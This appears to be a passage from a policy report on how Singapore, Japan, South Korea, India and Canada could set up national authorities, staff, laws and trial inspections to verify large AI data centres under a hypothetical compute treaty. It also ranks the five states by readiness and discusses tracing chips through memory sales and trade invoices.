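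AI data centres complicate this because the landlord may control the doors, while a cloud company controls the network and a developer controls the software. All three have to accept the rules, or inspectors may get into the building but find nobody there who can open the job records. Talks are going badly if the list of restricted areas keeps growing and the operator offers no other way to check them. A company may have good reason to keep inspectors away from model weights, but it should offer power readings or network records instead.

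An escort's job is both legal and technical. According to the inspection guide of India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical inspection starts with a standard notice that gives the purpose and type of inspection, the point of entry and the expected arrival time. An AI treaty's notice would also have to name the computer systems the inspectors want to examine, so that the escorts could bring the right engineers.

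Sending both an official and an institute engineer on every visit is safer than looking for people who can do both jobs, though a government could train its officials in computing or the engineers in inspection law. Officials know how to handle a refusal and preserve evidence, and engineers can tell whether a company's answer makes sense. The engineer should be good enough that the official doesn't have to ask the company's staff to explain the inspectors' own questions.

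The inspectorate could take over part of the training. The OPCW holds annual and regional meetings of national authorities, runs workshops, and supplies tools to help states carry out the Convention. A new AI inspectorate would have few courses ready, so the first members would have to train with one another.

### Holding a trial inspection

The easiest place for a trial is a data centre that the government owns or pays for, such as one that supplies chips to India's subsidised computing service. Nobody has to negotiate over a competitor's secrets, and officials can repeat the trial. But a public operator is unlikely to refuse entry or dispute the inspectors' measurements, so the authority should hold a second trial at a private site whose operator volunteers, with a few days' notice and the company's lawyers present.

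Officials could make either trial more useful by asking the operator to leave 50 chips out of the practice declaration without telling the inspection team. A team that finds the undeclared chips has shown that it can check an inventory. If everybody agrees that a trial went well and nobody changes a form or procedure afterwards, the trial probably didn't test the inspectors.

Foreign guests would make a trial inspection more realistic, and some governments can invite them without a treaty. South Korea's foreign ministry lets agencies make arrangements with foreign counterparts on matters within the agencies' own responsibilities, provided that these create no legal duties for the state. Rediff's *No Cabinet Nod Needed For Some PM Visit Pacts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 India stopped requiring prior cabinet approval for some documents signed during official visits, if the foreign ministry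 has vetted them and they contain no binding financial commitments. A short agreement to host Singaporean engineers for a week might qualify.

### A hypothetical timetable

Suppose all five states sign a treaty on 1 January 2027. It requires each member to declare its large data centres within 30 days after the treaty takes effect and to accept inspectors one year after it takes effect. No such treaty exists, and the timetable rests on these assumptions:

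- A large data centre has at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment. Each state has about 50, close to the number that Singapore expects to license.
- Each state uses a ministry or regulator as its authority and the AI institute as its technical agent. Canada uses the commission planned in Bill C-34, and parliament passes that bill in 2027.
- Drafting and hiring both start on the day of signature.
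- The authority needs a core team of 20: ten to check declarations, six to escort inspectors and four for legal work and liaison. Half are on loan from other public bodies.
- Site rules cover three data centres at first, and officials can finish half of that work before the law takes effect.
- The first full declaration takes two months after the law takes effect, and a trial inspection takes one month.
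- Every government has the votes it needs, and no election, court case or accident changes the pace.

A team of 20 is small but should be enough for the first year. If the treaty copied the chemical weapons formula for Schedule 3 sites, a state with 50 declared data centres would receive at most five routine visits a year. If each visit took two weeks, as chemical inspections in Japan do, five would occupy one team for ten weeks. Resident inspectors or a lower threshold would require many more people.

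All figures in the table are estimated months.

| State | Draft the law | Pass it | Write the rules and start it | Law, total | Core staff | Site rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3–5 | 2–3 | 3–6 | 8–14 | 6–12 | 4–8 |
| Japan | 4–8 | 3–4 | 3–6 | 10–18 | 6–12 | 4–8 |
| South Korea | 4–6 | 3–6 | 4–8 | 11–20 | 8–14 | 4–8 |
| India | 5–9 | 3–9 | 6–12 | 14–30 | 12–20 | 6–10 |
| Canada | 5–9 | 5–12 | 8–15 | 18–36 | 10–18 | 4–8 |

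The legal estimates are based on recent laws. Singapore took about three months from public consultation to passing its data-centre bill. Japan's cabinet sent the AI Promotion Act to parliament on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence*. Japan's Cabinet Office records that parliament passed it on 28 May and that it took full effect on 1 September. Because the law contained no fines or inspections, its six months from submission to full effect are the low end of the range for Japan.

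South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect almost 13 months after it passed. The estimate assumes a shorter wait because the ministry would be extending a system it already runs. If parliament allowed 13 months again, the upper end of the estimate would rise from 20 months to 25. Competition for parliamentary time could cause further delay, since seven of the nine amendments members proposed in summer 2026 had already gone to committee by early August, as 안 reported.

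India's range is wide because the government has not yet published even a consultation paper on its domestic AI law. Canada's is longer mainly because the commission does not exist and the government tables a treaty for 21 sitting days before it introduces the implementing bill. Those days take more than four weeks while parliament is sitting, and much longer if they run into the summer break.

The staffing estimates are the weakest because only J-AISI's current staff numbers are confirmed. Japan and Singapore have the shortest range because J-AISI is already expanding and IMDA will need people for its data-centre licences anyway. India has the longest because its institute is the least developed.

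A state is ready for inspectors once it has its law and staff, has finished the other half of its site rules and has held a trial run. For Japan in the fast case, this takes 13 months: ten for the law, two for the rest of the site rules and one for the trial run.

| State | First full declaration, months after signature | Ready for inspectors, months after signature | Earliest the treaty could take effect without a missed deadline |
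|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10–16 | 11–19 | Month 9–15 |
| Japan | 12–20 | 13–23 | Month 11–19 |
| South Korea | 13–22 | 14–25 | Month 12–21 |
| India | 16–32 | 18–36 | Month 15–31 |
| Canada | 20–38 | 21–41 | Month 19–37 |

In every state, the 30-day declaration deadline is harder to meet than the inspection deadline. In the fast case, Japan could meet the declaration deadline only if the treaty took effect in month 11 or later, but it could meet the inspection deadline even if the treaty took effect in month 1. Negotiators who want an early start could therefore give new members six months for the first declaration and keep the inspection date as it is.

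If the treaty took effect one year after signature, Singapore would have a reasonable chance of declaring on time, while Japan and South Korea would manage it only if almost nothing went wrong. If it took effect after two years, all three should be ready even in the slow case. Canada passes the necessary law before it ratifies, so it would probably ratify late and avoid a breach. India's cabinet could ratify at once, but would have to wait until the country was ready to comply to avoid the same risk.

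The tasks have to overlap for these figures to hold. Japan's fast case would look like this:

| Months after signature | Law | Staff | Companies and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Draft the bill | Hire and borrow the core team | Build the list of large sites |
| 4–7 | Diet debates the treaty and the bill | Complete the team and begin training | Test the declaration form with volunteers |
| 7–10 | Write the rules | Train escorts | Begin talks on site rules in month 8 |
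| 10–12 | Law in force | Check declarations | Companies declare; sign the site rules |
| 12–13 | Correct forms and procedures | Escort the trial inspection | Host the trial inspection |

If Japan waited for its law to take effect before hiring anyone, it would need 19 to 35 months to be ready for inspectors instead of 13 to 23. A finance ministry may prefer to wait, to avoid paying staff for a treaty that parliament might reject. Lending existing officials would limit that risk, as they could go back to their old jobs.

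India could shorten its legal stage by starting with a temporary ordinance, which would avoid the initial wait for parliament. By the same arithmetic, it could then be ready in 16 to 27 months. In the fast case, hiring would delay inspections more than the law would, so an ordinance would help little if the government had not started recruiting.

### Ranking the five

The five states rank differently for each job. The table orders them by how soon each could do the job under the hypothetical treaty and by what its officials can already do.

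| Job | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving declarations | Singapore | Japan | South Korea | India | Canada |
| Testing models | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | Canada | India |
| Entering premises for routine inspections | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | India | Canada |

Singapore leads on declarations because its new law covers data centres themselves and will require regular reports from them. Japan and South Korea are almost level, and a few months' delay in either parliament would change their order. Japan's position also depends on an unpublished bill.

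The ranking for model testing mostly follows the institutes' roles in the joint exercises. Korea AISI ranks above J-AISI because it has run more experiments of its own, but Japan's much larger budget could reverse that order by 2028.

South Korea ranks above Japan for entry, although the timetable puts it slightly later. Its officials already have a right to enter AI companies' premises, and they could use that right if the treaty law were late. India ranks fourth because an ordinance could provide a right of entry quickly. Canada has better rules on paper, since the warrant in Bill C-34 requires no suspicion, but a commission is needed to use them.

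South Korea has the strongest entry powers in force that any of the five parliaments wrote for AI, but they are narrow and the ministry has mostly suspended them. For gathering information, India's CERT-In has a more useful power today. It is therefore only partly right to put South Korea ahead on powers in force, Japan on staff growth and pending law, and Singapore on private testers, with Canada and India waiting for a statute.

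Japan is ahead on published staff targets, though it is unconfirmed whether J-AISI has grown beyond the 31 people it had in April. Japan's pending law is weaker than Singapore's data-centre bill, which has passed and covers the relevant buildings. Singapore is also the only one of the five with a list of accredited private testers, but those firms would help little with declarations or inspections.

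All five countries need legislation, because none has a law that requires companies to declare training runs or gives foreign inspectors access to data centres. Canada and India are further behind mainly because they have less existing law to amend.

### Whether these states matter

An obvious objection to focusing on these five countries is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A treaty that bound the United States and China would cover most of the dangerous work, and one that left either out would achieve little, whatever arrangements countries such as Japan or Canada made.

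But if only the United States and China limited training at home, a company could rent computing elsewhere. Canada is choosing among proposals for very large data centres, India aims for 100,000 chips in its public computing service, and South Korea's draft 2027 budget for AI servers would buy nearly as many H100s. With that many chips, a training run can reach the draft treaty's ceiling within hours.

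These figures mix proposals, targets and budgets, and most of the Canadian sites may never be built. They still show that at least three of the five countries could host training runs that a treaty would limit, whoever owned the model. A treaty that covered only the two largest powers would give developers a reason to train in countries like these.

South Korea also matters because two of its companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. An H100 uses five stacks of it. If the two companies had to report how many stacks they sold and to whom, the inspectorate could estimate how many AI chips the buyers could make. Five million stacks, for instance, would be enough for about a million H100s. If chipmakers accounted for only 800,000, inspectors would have a reason to look for the rest, although the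 sales figures would not show which country to search.

Singapore matters because of its trade records. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there, according to its annual report. Most of those chips went to other countries, but the buyers' paperwork was in Singapore. A Singaporean authority with access to those invoices could help inspectors trace chips that never entered the country. New US licences for advanced chip sales to Singapore suggest that American officials also consider the trade important.

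The same reasoning applies to states outside this group. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are also building large data centres, and a developer trying to avoid inspection would compare them with all five. If only Singapore and Japan were ready when the treaty took effect, some of these developers would probably go to a country that wasn't ready.
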